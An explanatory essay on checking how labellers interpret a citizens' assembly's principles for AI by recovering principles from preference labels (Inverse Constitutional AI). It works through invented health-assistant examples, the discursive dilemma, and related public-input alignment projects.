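# Recovering principles from preference labels to check how an assembly's principles were interpreted

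## The two round trips between principles and labels

Recovering principles from preference labels is a way to check how someone interpreted a set of written principles for an AI system, in this case principles from a citizens' assembly or a similar body. Before developers can test a model against the principles, someone has to turn them into many labels, each recording which of two answers to a prompt is better. The check reverses this process. A language model is given the labels but not the principles, and proposes a list of principles that would explain the labels. If that list resembles what the assembly wrote, whoever wrote the labels may have understood the assembly correctly. The strength of this inference depends on which two things are compared.

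### What an assembly hands over

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* defines a citizens' assembly as a group of people who are chosen by lottery to broadly represent a community and who spend significant time learning and deliberating to find common ground. In the sequence the OECD sets out, members then draft recommendations in their own words, and the public authority responds to each one with a rationale.

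*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), a report from the AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, describes an assembly held in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were interested and free for all four days, and 40 took part. They produced 20 proposals. The participants watched the final edits being made on a large screen, and the published French wording is exactly what they approved. They never formally approved the English translation, so English-speaking readers don't see the wording the assembly agreed on.

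The participants were addressing society and policymakers. Their proposals include a federal office for AI, a label for works made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. These proposals don't determine which of two chatbot answers is better.

Other deliberations have dealt more directly with how models should behave. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported on a forum with the technology company Meta, where participants deliberated on 38 proposals about how AI should engage with its users. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a randomly selected council of 100 Americans that would choose three sets of principles for AI models. Developers would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts, so disputes over what a principle means would also affect who may sell to the government.

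### Why evaluation needs labels

A principle such as "be respectful" can't be tested directly, so a person or model (the labeller) looks at a prompt with two candidate responses (an item) and records which response is more respectful. That record is a label. The labeller has to interpret the principles to write labels, and the check is about that interpretation.

Developers use labels of this kind to train models and to rank them. On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, for instance, the choices of ordinary users determine the rankings. But a label records only the choice, so anyone who wants to know why the labeller preferred one response has to infer the reason. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) centres on this limitation.

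### Constitutional AI and its inverse

A constitution, in this literature, is a list of written principles that a developer uses to judge or train a model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, gave the method its name at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to train a harmless assistant from roughly ten principles, without any human labels for harm. Their training has two stages:

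- The model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content, criticises its own answer under a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune a model on the rewrites.
- The fine-tuned model generates two responses to each prompt, and a language model answers a multiple-choice question about which of them is best according to a principle. The answers train a preference model, which scores responses, and the scores become the reward in reinforcement learning.

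The multiple-choice question matters here because it turns a principle into a label. Bai and colleagues accurately describe their preference model as distilling "LM interpretations of a set of principles", since the training data reflects one language model's reading of the text. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the situation to law, where one body makes a rule, another applies it to cases and a third enforces the outcome. When a model applies a principle, its interpretation may vary with the principle's framing, the scenarios the model has encountered before, and chance in the sampling of principles.

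Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) goes from judgments back to principles. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start with a set of labels and look for the constitution that lets a language model reconstruct as many of them as possible, with a limit on the number of principles. Their algorithm has a model propose principles, then filters them by testing. They describe this as lossy compression and acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same labels equally well. They judge a constitution by how well it reconstructs the labels, wherever the labels came from, and their formulation doesn't refer to a true or original constitution.

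### An invented assembly

In an invented example, an assembly adopts four principles for an assistant that answers health questions, and a labeller then labels 200 items. The table gives the number of items to which each principle applies, as the assembly reads it. Coverage is that number as a share of all 200.

| Invented principle | Items | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cite sources | 120 | 60% |
| Treat disputed questions fairly | 50 | 25% |
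| Use plain language | 140 | 70% |
| Never talk a person out of seeing a doctor (overrides the rest) | 6 | 3% |

The counts add up to 316 for 200 items, so some items fall under more than one principle. The counts for sources and plain language add up to 260, so at least 60 items fall under both. On some of those, the response with the better references will be harder to read. The invented text ranks the doctor principle first but doesn't rank the other three, so the labeller has to.

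The doctor principle matters most to the invented assembly but hardly ever comes up, which is a realistic combination. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) argue that learning principles from preference data under-emphasises those about safety and harm, which are rarely relevant in normal use but critical when they are.

One of the six invented items shows that a principle against talking people out of seeing a doctor can be read in more than one way. A user describes two weeks of mild chest pain and asks whether it could be a pulled muscle. Response A explains in short sentences, with a link to a hospital's website, that muscle strain is common and usually passes. Response B has longer sentences and no source, and it urges the user to get the pain examined. Response A never mentions doctors, but the invented assembly meant its principle to cover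 reassurance of this kind, so Response B should win. A labeller who thinks the principle forbids only open discouragement will see no breach, judge the responses on sources and plain language instead, and prefer Response A.

### The chain, and what each round trip compares

Six things follow one another between the assembly and the end of the check:

assembly's intent → text → interpretation → labels → recovered principles → rebuilt labels

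The intent is what the members had in mind. The text is the assembly's output, which in the example is the four invented sentences. The interpretation is the labeller's. Part of it may be written down as guidelines, but most of it is in the labeller's head or, if the labeller is a model, in its weights and prompt. The labels are 200 entries, each naming one response. From these, a model called the discoverer proposes principles. Another model, the annotator, decides which response each principle favours on each item, or that the principle does not apply. The principles that survive are the recovered principles. Finally, an executor, which can be a language model or a simple rule such as a majority vote, applies the whole recovered list to each item to produce the rebuilt labels. The division into discoverer, annotator and executor comes from Clifford and colleagues, and it is useful because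 each of the three can go wrong separately.

The *principle round trip* goes from the original text to the labels to the recovered principles, which are compared with the text. Both are short lists in ordinary language, so somebody has to judge whether "back up claims with references" is the same principle as "cite sources", and whether a missing override is a small or large difference.

The *label round trip* goes from the original labels to the recovered principles and then to the rebuilt labels. Comparing the rebuilt labels with the originals only requires counting matches. If the executor correctly rebuilds 160 of the 200 invented labels, reconstruction accuracy is 80%.

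The label round trip therefore starts only after the labeller has interpreted the principles. It does not use the assembly's text, so one can run it just as well on labels that were never based on written principles. Findeis and colleagues did so with data from Chatbot Arena, whose users picked the answer they liked. A high score means that the recovered list summarises the labels well, but a labeller who consistently misread the assembly can produce labels that are just as easy to summarise.

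The principle round trip includes the labeller's interpretation of the assembly's principles, so a misreading may show up in the recovered list. But a difference between the recovered list and the assembly's could also come from the discoverer or the annotator.

### Consistency and faithfulness

Both round trips measure consistency, meaning agreement between two points on the chain that exist in writing. An interpretation is faithful if it decides items as the assembly meant its principles to decide them. Faithfulness is therefore a relation between the labeller's reading and the members' intent, neither of which is fully recorded. Inferring faithfulness from consistency requires a further argument, which can be wrong either way, since a round trip can show high consistency for an unfaithful interpretation or low consistency for a faithful one.

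In the invented example, one labeller thinks the doctor principle forbids only open discouragement. A discoverer that detects this pattern at all might produce "never tell a person not to see a doctor", which most people would accept as a match for the assembly's sentence. The labels rebuilt from it could match the originals too. Both comparisons would then show a match even though the label on the chest-pain item is wrong.

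The comparison of texts can fail even when a labeller understood the invented assembly perfectly. If the more cautious responses in the set also happen to be longer, the discoverer may propose "prefer the more detailed response", which the assembly never wrote. Bell and colleagues make the general point that preference labels underdetermine principles, because unrelated or even conflicting reasons can lie behind the same choice.

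Access control, a neighbouring field, keeps the two ideas separate in practice. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to extract rules about who may open which resource in a computer system from ordinary sentences. Automatic checks confirm that the rules are well formed, but a rule that names the wrong resource still passes if that resource exists. A back-translation check therefore puts the rule back into words, and a language model judges it against the original sentence. A person then reviews every flagged rule alongside its source sentence and decides what to do.

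That last step works because the source sentence can usually settle the matter, but with an assembly, the meaning of the source sentence is often in dispute. For example, a labeller can't tell from "Never talk a person out of seeing a doctor" whether reassurance counts. It would help to consult records of the deliberation or ask the members themselves.

Forty people can approve a sentence while picturing different cases, and a vote on the wording does not reveal this. For some items, then, the assembly seems to have no single intent to be faithful to, and it is unclear what misinterpreting it would mean. This is much less of a problem for items where members would agree at once if somebody showed them the two responses, and a labeller can get those items wrong too.

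### What researchers have tested so far

No published study appears to have run the full principle round trip on the output of a real assembly, but the relevant work is scattered over several fields, so one may exist. Researchers have tested the parts of the round trip separately.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest real case of the forward direction. The researchers gathered 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes from 1,002 US adults on Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements. This involved far less deliberation than an assembly. The researchers filtered and merged the statements, reworded them as instructions for choosing between responses, and trained a model on them. They acknowledge that the selection, merging and rewording each threaten the claim that the final principles represent the public's views. They also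 had no direct measure of whether the model followed the principles, and they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model. Their evaluations covered social bias, political leaning, general ability and human ratings, all of which can improve even if the researchers misunderstood the participants.

Several other projects also go forward only:

- In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria.
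- The developers of the Swiss language model in *Apertus* (2025) had another model rate responses from 1 to 9 for adherence to a Swiss AI Charter.
- *AI for Abolition?* (2025) describes a planned evaluation in which annotators choose between pairs of outputs, with values from interviews and focus groups as the constitution.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses results from deliberative polls, including the Meta forum, as a standard for assessing how models shift their users' opinions. It does not recover principles.

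The closest thing to a principle round trip in the backward direction is an experiment by Findeis and colleagues on synthetic data. They built three small datasets from known principles, each with three principles and ten pairs of texts per principle. One used arbitrary tastes, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon to raspberry ice cream. Another used truthfulness, helpfulness and politeness, and the last reversed those labels. They report that the recovered constitutions "often closely correspond" to the original principles.

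This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Each principle had its own third of the data, compared with 3% for the doctor principle in the invented example. No principle overrode another. The labels followed from simple rules, so a labeller had little room to misread anything. The researchers judged the correspondence by their own qualitative impression and did not score it.

Clifford and colleagues tested the method on real preferences, using three public datasets and six model set-ups. A language model acting as executor, given principles from the standard ICAI procedure, reproduced an average of 64.5% of the labels it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. These datasets have no founding text, so there was nothing to compare the recovered principles with.

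Legal formalisation offers a fuller round trip. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a language model translates 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law into formal logic, and a round trip then verifies the translations. The method works only where software can formally check whether two versions of a rule are equivalent, which it can't do for two lists of principles in plain English.

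## Turning an assembly's principles into labels, and what the labels leave out

The labeller in the invented example has to turn four sentences into 200 labels, which takes five steps: writing down how to read each principle, choosing the items, recording a vote for each principle on each item, resolving conflicts between those votes, and storing the result. In practice, people often do several of these steps at once in their heads. Keeping them separate helps because a mismatch between the original and recovered principles could come from any step, and a file that lists only the winners doesn't show which.

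### Writing down the reading

For each principle, the labeller has to decide when it applies and what counts as following it better. For example, they must decide whether a bare link satisfies "cite sources", whether three weak references beat one good one, and which health questions are "disputed". A one-sentence written reading of the doctor principle could settle the chest-pain item by saying that the principle applies whenever a user describes symptoms that could need medical attention, and that a response breaks it by openly discouraging a visit or by reassuring the user so much that a visit seems pointless.

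The AI company OpenAI does something similar for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes two aids to interpretation. Decision rubrics list the considerations to weigh in grey areas. Short worked examples usually pair a compliant response with a violation, often on a hard prompt near the boundary. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response supplies the plan, while the violation begins with the ethics of the business. Examples like this probably clarify the intended interpretation better than more explanation would, since the explanation needs interpreting too. The chest-pain item would make a good first example for the invented assembly.

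The best reason to write down the labeller's interpretation is that the assembly's members can then check it. If the labeller has written that only open discouragement counts, a member can object before any labels exist, which takes much less work than discovering the problem later by recovering principles from the labels. The drawback is that people may start treating the written interpretation as if the assembly had adopted it. That seems the smaller problem, because the labeller will apply some interpretation whether or not it is written down.

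Showing members actual cases should help here. Huang and colleagues note that people may agree on a principle and still disagree about how to implement it. They suggest giving participants examples of model behaviour and asking them to judge particular cases.

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, splitting the work between the public and experts for prompts about mental health. Konya and colleagues worry that people who judge responses mix up what they want with what they expect to happen. Someone who wants a user in a health crisis to survive may choose a response in the mistaken belief that it will help. So the public approved objectives (outcomes to seek or avoid, and values to respect), and experts wrote rules for observable behaviour that they expected to achieve those objectives.

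About 600 participants, representative of the US public, and seven mental health experts took part. Public support for the sets of objectives ranged from 96% to 98%. The experts then wrote 9 to 27 rules for each of three kinds of prompt and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. Their judgments averaged 0.35 on a scale from -1 to 1. That figure looks low partly because it averages over all the objectives, and a good rule may be irrelevant to most of them. Still, even when nearly everyone supports an objective, whoever writes the rules has to decide much of what it means.

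### Choosing the items

Items can come from a random sample of real conversations, or someone can write them to test particular principles. A random sample has roughly the same mix of conversations as ordinary use, and nobody can steer the result by picking convenient cases. But it has few items to which the rarer principles apply.

If a principle has coverage *p*, a random sample of *n* items contains *np* relevant ones on average, and none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The doctor principle in the invented example has coverage of 3%, so a random sample of 100 items contains 3 relevant ones on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the chance that it contains two or fewer is about 42%. A labeller who draws 100 items will therefore probably get at least one that is relevant to the doctor principle, but too few to show how anyone interprets it.

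Thirty relevant items would be more useful. Finding that many takes about 1,000 random items on average, or about 1,300 to be 95% sure of reaching 30. Someone could instead write 30 relevant items.

Even these figures are optimistic, because an item can fall under a principle without testing it. If both responses urge the user to see a doctor, the principle doesn't separate them. If this happens on half the relevant items, only 1.5% of random items test the principle. The chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 then rises to about 22%, and finding 30 requires about 2,000 random items.

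Telling two readings apart is even harder. If one response says outright that the user doesn't need a doctor, labellers with the narrow and broad readings will both reject it. They will disagree only on items where a response merely reassures the user, like the one about chest pain.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a suite of test items that OpenAI wrote specifically to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. According to OpenAI, the suite tries to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible with a small number of representative examples, and one of its uses is to check whether models interpret the text as the company intended.

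Adding written items changes the proportions, so an overall score no longer describes ordinary use. The labeller can deal with this by recording where each item came from and scoring the written items separately from the rest. A more serious drawback is that the items reflect the writer's own reading of the principle. Someone who thinks the doctor principle forbids only open discouragement will write 30 items about open discouragement, and all 30 labels will be correct. It would be sensible to have a few members write items too, or at least someone who reads the principle differently.

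When two responses differ only in whether they recommend a doctor, the label is easy to explain. Real responses usually also differ in length, tone and detail, so a set made only of pairs with a single difference would make recovering the principles look easier than it is.

### Voting on each principle, and who votes

For each item, the labeller records whether each principle favours Response A, favours Response B, is tied between them, or does not apply. On the chest-pain item, the principles on sources and plain language favour A, the doctor principle favours B, and the principle on fairness in disputed questions does not apply. The invented set has 800 such entries, and the principle applies in 316 of them. A labeller with the narrow reading of the doctor principle would enter a tie or "does not apply" for it on the chest-pain item, and anyone reading the entries could spot this.

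Alternatively, people can give each item a single overall judgment. This takes less time, and they may notice things about a response that no principle covers. That may be an advantage for ordinary preference data, but not here, because the labels are supposed to follow from the assembly's principles, and nobody can tell from a single judgment whether they do.

Who should do the voting depends on how many labels there are and how vague the principles are.

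A model can label thousands of items cheaply, but it brings preferences from its earlier training. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports this problem with a reasoning model that OpenAI used to rank responses according to the Model Spec. The model was told only to apply the text, but earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how it interpreted the text. The rankings also depend on the model used, since models can differ on a single principle.

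Staff who attended the deliberation know more about what members meant, and can ask them. But there are few such staff, and those who work for the developer have a stake in the outcome. During its internal review, OpenAI could consult people who knew the intended interpretation, but it could not do so for the hundreds of thousands of rankings required at the earlier stage.

It is affordable to have several recruited annotators judge each item, which shows where they disagree. But they weren't at the assembly, and where a principle is vague, they will probably fall back on their own preferences.

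An assembly's members are closest to what its principles were intended to mean. If all 40 members of an assembly labelled all 200 items, they would make 8,000 judgments. If five members labelled each item, the total would be 1,000, or 25 per member, which seems reasonable to ask.

The results from Konya and colleagues are encouraging for models that work from precise written rules. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored responses against each rule, and mental health experts rated 65 responses against the objectives behind the rules. The combined rule scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.841. A response the experts considered aligned had about a 96% chance of scoring higher than one they considered misaligned (AUC 0.964). The researchers acknowledge that they studied one field with a small sample, and a principle such as "use plain language" is not a precise rule. The best arrangement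 for an assembly is probably to have a model label every item from a written interpretation of its principles and have members label the few dozen items on which plausible interpretations differ.

### Resolving conflicts

The votes on the chest-pain item point both ways, so the labeller needs a rule for combining them.

Under strict priority, the label follows the highest-ranked principle that favors one response over the other. The invented text gives the doctor principle this rank, so the label favors Response B. OpenAI uses a version of this approach that assigns an authority level to each policy and instruction. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a hard safety rule takes precedence over the request. If a user asks the model to roast them, the request generally takes precedence over a lower-ranked policy against abuse.

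Weights are more flexible. Konya and colleagues give each response a score

R = Σ wᵣsᵣ / Σ wᵣ

where the sum runs over the rules that apply, sᵣ is how well the response follows rule *r* on a scale from -1 to 1, and wᵣ is the rule's weight. Their weights are the experts' estimates of how much each rule helps the objectives. A simple weighted vote shows what this does to an override. With equal weights, the chest-pain item goes 2 to 1 to Response A. To make the doctor principle win every time, its weight has to be larger than the other three combined, so more than 3 if they each have a weight of 1. Weights of a more ordinary size would turn "overrides the rest" into "counts for somewhat more". Konya and colleagues also point out that their formula assumes each rule's effect is independent of the others.

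The labeller could instead decide conflicts case by case, which allows good judgment but leaves no rule to check. Or the labeller could send the item back to the members and store no label until they answer. This is slow, but for a few important items it may be the only option that avoids guessing.

In the invented set, most of the trouble comes from the 60 or more items that fall under both sources and plain language, two principles the assembly left unranked. If one labeller always put sources first and another always put plain language first, they would disagree on every item where the two principles favour different responses, but neither would have violated the text. Either way, the labels will contain a ranking that the assembly never adopted. If the discoverer later proposes "prefer well-sourced answers even when they are harder to read", it will be describing a real pattern in the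 labels but not a principle the assembly wrote.

### What the stored label drops

After all this, the usual record for the chest-pain item is the letter B.

The label omits the reason for the choice, since B could equally reflect a preference for longer sentences or for answers without a link. It also omits the priority among the principles, which can be misleading. Two of the three applicable principles favoured Response A but were overridden, so to someone who sees only the label, the item looks like evidence against citing sources and against plain language.

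Exceptions are hard to see even in a large set. Suppose the written reading exempts users who say that a doctor has already examined them. The exception shows up only if the set includes such users, and with six items on the whole principle, it may include one or none. A single label that differs from the others will look like a mistake.

A label also doesn't record how much better the preferred response was. It is the same whether Response B was slightly better or Response A could have led to someone's death. It also doesn't show whether the preferred response was good. The labeller has to pick one even if neither response cites any sources, so "cite sources" becomes "prefer the response with more sources", and a ban on something becomes a preference for less of it.

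If several people voted, the label also omits how much they disagreed. A vote of 21 to 19 among 40 members gives the same label as a vote of 40 to 0. If no item has responses that differ in how well they follow some principle, an assembly could delete that principle without changing any of the 200 labels.

Most of these losses can be avoided by storing more than the label. The labeller can keep the votes on each principle, the version of the written reading, the rule that settled any conflict, a short reason, and the number of people on each side. This takes little extra effort once the labelling is done. Bare labels are still the standard input for training and for ICAI, and a check of the labels alone has to use them. The fuller record should stay hidden from the discoverer during that check, because recovering principles from labels that carry reasons is a different and easier task. After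 the check, the record is the obvious place to look for the cause of a mismatch.

### When members vote item by item

Majority voting can produce labels that contradict the members' own principles, so the labels may be unfaithful even if the members label everything themselves. Suppose three members of the invented assembly judge the chest-pain item. They agree that Response A breaks the doctor principle if reassurance counts as talking a person out of a visit and Response A reassures the user.

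| Invented member | Does reassurance count? | Does Response A reassure? | Does A break the principle? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | No | No | A |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No | A |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | B |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | A |

Member 1 regards "muscle strain is common and usually passes" as plain information. Member 2 thinks it is reassurance but that the principle allows it. All three members are consistent, and the majority label is A. But a majority also thinks the principle doesn't allow reassurance, and a majority thinks Response A reassures. Together, those two views imply that the label should be B.

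If enough items are labelled this way, the discoverer may recover the narrow reading of the principle. Someone comparing that reading with the majority's view would wrongly conclude that the labeller had misread the assembly.

This is the discursive dilemma, which List and Pettit (2002) developed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* from a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Of three judges, one finds a valid contract but no breach, one finds a breach but no valid contract, and one finds both. If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant is found not liable by 2 to 1. If they vote separately on the contract and the breach, each is affirmed by 2 to 1, so the defendant is liable.

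Even unanimous labels can fail to reflect what the majority thinks about the underlying reasons. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee thinks a different condition is not met, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though a majority believes each condition is met.

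List and Pettit also prove that the problem affects any procedure that shares certain features with simple majority voting, as long as members may hold any rational combination of judgments. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that the paradox goes away if the members' judgments fit a particular structure. One would have to examine a real assembly's votes to find out whether its members' judgments fit. The problem arises only when different people reject different premises, so it may be uncommon. If Members 1 and 2 had both said that reassurance doesn't count, the majority would have accepted the narrow reading and label A would have followed from it.

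One remedy is to have members vote on how to read each principle and on what each response does, and then derive the labels from those votes. The labels will then fit the principles, but some will go against what most members would have chosen on seeing the item. This might mean members want to change the principle, and List and Pettit point out that a group can restore consistency by giving up a premise instead of the conclusion. So it makes sense to also collect direct votes on the labels for a few important items and show members where the two kinds of vote conflict.

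### Three projects with public input

Three projects have each carried out parts of this process with about a thousand people. None was a citizens' assembly in the strict sense, because the participants didn't deliberate together. Huang and colleagues list deliberation between participants as a possible improvement to Collective Constitutional AI. Participants in OpenAI's survey ranked responses individually, and OpenAI says its method needs more time for deliberation. The third project, CoVal, used the same participants as OpenAI's survey.

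Collective Constitutional AI shows how much organizers can shape principles before anyone writes a label. Huang and colleagues seeded the online vote with 21 example statements, and participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. Moderators kept 275 of the 1,127 contributed statements. They removed duplicates and nonsense, but also "The AI should report illegal activity", on the grounds that a constitution could not give the model that ability.

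The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. They sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, estimated the probability of agreement within each group, and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement with 85% agreement in both groups scores 0.7225, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The cut-off was arbitrary. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the top public statements until they had 95 ideas too, mainly to keep the two training runs comparable.

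Multiplying protects a small group better than a simple majority would, since one group's strong objection can block a statement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern. The method also removes the most contested questions. One statement put the common good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed for lack of consensus across the groups, so the final constitution contains neither and doesn't record that people were divided.

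Merging and rewording produced 75 principles, mostly in the form "Choose the response that...". For instance, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. These small changes turned standards for one response into comparisons between two. Some of the resulting principles leave nearly all the judgment to the labeller. One is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which Konya and colleagues use as their example of a principle whose application is itself a value judgment.

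The researchers didn't weight the principles, although they acknowledge that some probably mattered more to people than others. They also used the same set of harmful prompts to generate training pairs for both the public and the standard constitution, and later suggested that prompts tailored to the public principles might have been better. For example, the public constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is most creative", and prompts about harmful behaviour can't have tested it very often.

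OpenAI's collective alignment survey, published in August 2025, started instead from a text the company had already written, the Model Spec. Over 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. Three of the four responses came from a process that aimed to represent different realistic opinions about the best answer, which makes the rankings more likely to reflect values. The participants did not read the Model Spec as a whole. A reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, ranked the same responses according to the text.

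People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In these cases, the participant may have disagreed with the Model Spec, or the ranker may have misread it, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two. It also doesn't show that the ranker followed the text closely, because a ranker that has learned general human preferences could agree with people without doing so. OpenAI says it isn't feasible to determine without bias how the text applies, because the text leaves too much open.

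OpenAI also used the disagreements to propose changes to the text. In an automated process, a model suggested edits and kept those that improved the ranker's agreement with the participants. In parallel, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated process missed. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, and acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

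*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) preserves much of what an ordinary label loses by including criteria that participants in the same survey had written or rated. After ranking the four responses, each person rated six criteria for a good answer from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The cleaned dataset has 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. The argument for collecting criteria is that labels omit people's reasons. If researchers see only that people preferred one model's responses, they can attribute the preference to length, nuance, specificity or confidence.

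The dataset has a full version, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a core version, which keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another that it should provide relevant Islamic context. The core version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

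They tested the criteria on new responses to 140 of the prompts, with 982 raters, 297 of them new. The response that satisfied the criteria better won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The full version of the criteria ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the raters' combined ranking, and the core version 76%. So people's stated reasons predict individual choices only moderately well, partly because people disagree with each other. The core version leaves out most of the dissent and still does as well as the full one, so this kind of score can't be used to detect that dissent is missing.

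## Recovering a list of principles from the labels

In the invented example, the discoverer receives 200 items, each marked with the letter of the winning response, and must produce a short list of principles that would explain those letters. Most available methods build on ICAI or have been compared with it.

### What ICAI maximises

Findeis and colleagues define the problem as finding

arg max_c agreement(pₒ, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

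Here pₒ stands for the original labels and c for a constitution of at most n principles. A model M uses c to label the same items, producing the labels p_M(c). Agreement here means reconstruction accuracy.

Without the limit n, the best constitution could contain 200 principles, one for the winner of each item, which would repeat the labels without explaining them. The result also depends on M, because the formula scores a list by how well that particular model reproduces the labels when given it. The single principle "select the better response" would score well if M shared the labeller's taste. This is a weakness when an assembly's principles are mostly things that language models already favour, such as citing sources, because a list can then score well while leaving most of the decisions to the model.

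Nobody can search through every possible list of sentences, so ICAI looks for a good one in five steps.

### The five steps

**Generating candidates.** The discoverer takes one item at a time, with the preferred response marked, and writes several rules that might explain the choice. By default, it gets two prompts per item, both asking for rules of at most ten words that begin "Select the response that". One prompt asks only for rules about bad traits, because Findeis and colleagues found early on that a single prompt rarely produced rules about both good and bad traits. On the chest-pain item, the discoverer might propose selecting the response that recommends medical attention, the one with longer sentences, or the one without a link, since all three fit the label.

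**Clustering.** Three rules per prompt would give 1,200 candidates for the 200 invented items, many of them nearly identical. An embedding model converts each candidate into a list of numbers, so that candidates with similar meanings are close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into k groups. The value of k determines how many candidates the later steps will test, and therefore most of the computing cost. Good principles may go untested if k is too small, while a large k lets duplicates through.

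In its sampling step, ICAI keeps one randomly chosen candidate from each cluster. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) criticises this because candidates in its test runs were often tailored to the item they came from, and a random draw can pick one of these to represent the whole cluster. Its variant takes the candidate closest to the cluster's centre, which seems sensible and makes the result depend less on chance.

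**Testing.** The annotator sees the two responses and a batch of candidate principles, but not the label. For each candidate it answers A, B or "none", and the prompt does not allow ties. Comparing these votes with the labels gives the number of correct, incorrect and not relevant votes for each candidate.

**Filtering.** ICAI discards candidates that don't help to rebuild the labels, along with any that apply to less than 10% of the items. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and returns the top n. If a candidate has coverage *p* and accuracy *a* on *N* items, its score is

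correct − incorrect = N · p · (2a − 1)

so a broad rule that is right slightly more often than not can beat a narrow rule that is nearly always right. The table shows how this could turn out for six candidates in the invented example.

| Invented candidate: select the response that... | Applies to | Correct | Incorrect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| backs up claims with references | 120 | 96 | 24 | 72 |
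| includes links to outside sources | 110 | 88 | 22 | 66 |
| presents both sides of a dispute | 50 | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| is more detailed | 190 | 114 | 76 | 38 |
| uses simpler words | 140 | 88 | 52 | 36 |
| urges the user to see a doctor | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

With n = 4, the list would include two versions of the sources principle and a rule about detail that the invented assembly never wrote, but not the plain language principle. Removing one of the duplicates makes room for plain language. The doctor principle is right every time but falls below the 10% threshold, so it is left out of the ranking.

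The example also shows that while the formula defines the best list as a whole, the algorithm scores each principle as if it were alone, so two near-duplicates both get full credit for the same items. Findeis and colleagues offer an optional fix, which takes a longer list of top candidates, clusters them again, and keeps the best one from each cluster.

### Which steps matter

Findeis and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing or changing one part at a time and measuring how well a model could rebuild the labels from the resulting constitution. They used their three synthetic datasets and a sample from AlpacaEval, a public set of human preferences between responses, with every label in the sample reversed. The figures are percentage agreement, averaged over six runs.

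| Data | Full method | One neutral prompt | Five items per prompt | No deduplication | No testing or filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | 86.7 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 51.7 |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 92.2 | 89.4 | 98.3 | 93.9 | 69.4 |
| The same, reversed | 84.4 | 62.8 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 31.1 |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 66.4 | 65.9 | 72.1 | 70.0 | 40.8 |

Removing testing and filtering hurts the method by far the most, lowering its score by 23 to 53 percentage points. On both reversed datasets, the method then does worse than guessing. The discoverer's raw proposals are therefore a poor guide to the labels, and most of the method's value comes from checking them. Asking a chatbot which principles explain a file of labels skips this check, so the answer may be wrong even if it sounds convincing.

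Skipping deduplication lowers agreement on two datasets and raises it on the other two, though the paper's text and figures are partly inconsistent about which two. None of the changes exceeds seven points, and the standard deviation across runs is as high as 17 points, so they may be noise. Findeis and colleagues suggest that repetition helps when a model has to follow principles that go against its usual behavior. They still recommend deduplication in most cases, because it saves computation and makes the list easier to interpret.

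Deduplication probably matters more for comparing a list with an assembly's text than it did in this experiment, which measured only how well a model rebuilt the labels. A duplicate does little harm to that reconstruction, but in a short list that somebody has to read, it takes the place of another principle.

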